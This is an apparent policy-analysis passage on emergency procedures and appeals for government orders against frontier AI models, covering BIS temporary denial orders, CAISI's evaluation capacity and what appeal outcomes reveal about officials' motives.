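All four proposals are better at exposing unfair punishment than unfair leniency. If officials ignore a dangerous model because they like the company that made it, they issue no order, so nobody has anything to appeal. Anthropic's rule on equal treatment forbids this, but somebody would still have to notice the failure to act and have the right to challenge it. Congress would also have to limit the export powers that Lutnick used, or officials could bypass the new procedure by sending another letter.

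### Appeals in an emergency

Appeals may be too slow for urgent dangers. If a working jailbreak is spreading online, attackers can use it long before a judge hears both sides.

Rasser replies that officials can act first and justify the decision soon afterwards. His agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours, issue a temporary order if necessary, and publish a written determination within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Under a similar option in the Anthropic framework, emergency measures would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. The EU's AI Act also lets officials act before they hear the developer, as long as the hearing follows quickly.

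BIS already has an emergency procedure of this kind for suspected export violations. It can issue a temporary denial order, usually for up to 180 days, without hearing the company first. BIS must describe the violation it expects and explain why it could not wait. The company can then appeal to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to make a recommendation. BIS could not have used such an order against Anthropic without evidence of an imminent violation, but the procedure shows that it can act urgently and still provide written reasons and a prompt appeal.

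Sceptics also doubt that anyone can evaluate in 72 hours a frontier model that its developer has spent months testing. Rasser answers that the agency would only need to check one claim against tests it had already run before release. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff, so several urgent claims in one week could overwhelm it.

The timetable could also have let officials and Anthropic avoid a written determination by settling privately. If it had started on 12 June, the determination would have been due around the middle of July, two weeks after the controls ended. Congress could prevent this by requiring written findings even when officials withdraw an order early.

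### What the result of an appeal proves

Officials may allow an appeal because they are confident that they acted fairly, or because they know that judges defer to the government on national security or that the company cannot wait long enough for a decision. A right to appeal that nobody can use in time doesn't do much to deter officials from acting unfairly, and it produces few documents.

Government victories are also weak evidence of a proper motive. Suppose the government wins 90% of such cases when it acted for safety and 70% when it acted from a grudge, because judges defer to it either way. A victory is then only about 1.3 times as likely if the motive was safety. A defeat is stronger evidence, since it is three times as likely if the motive was a grudge, but officials can also lose for reasons unrelated to motive. For example, if a court had decided that remote access is not an export,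 the June order would have been unlawful even if everyone involved was sincerely afraid.

The question the court answered therefore matters. A judge who upholds an order because section 4821 prevents a fuller review has not examined why officials issued it. Reading the officials' messages and hearing them questioned under oath gives a judge much better evidence of why they acted, but other judges may still disagree, as they did over the Pentagon's designation.
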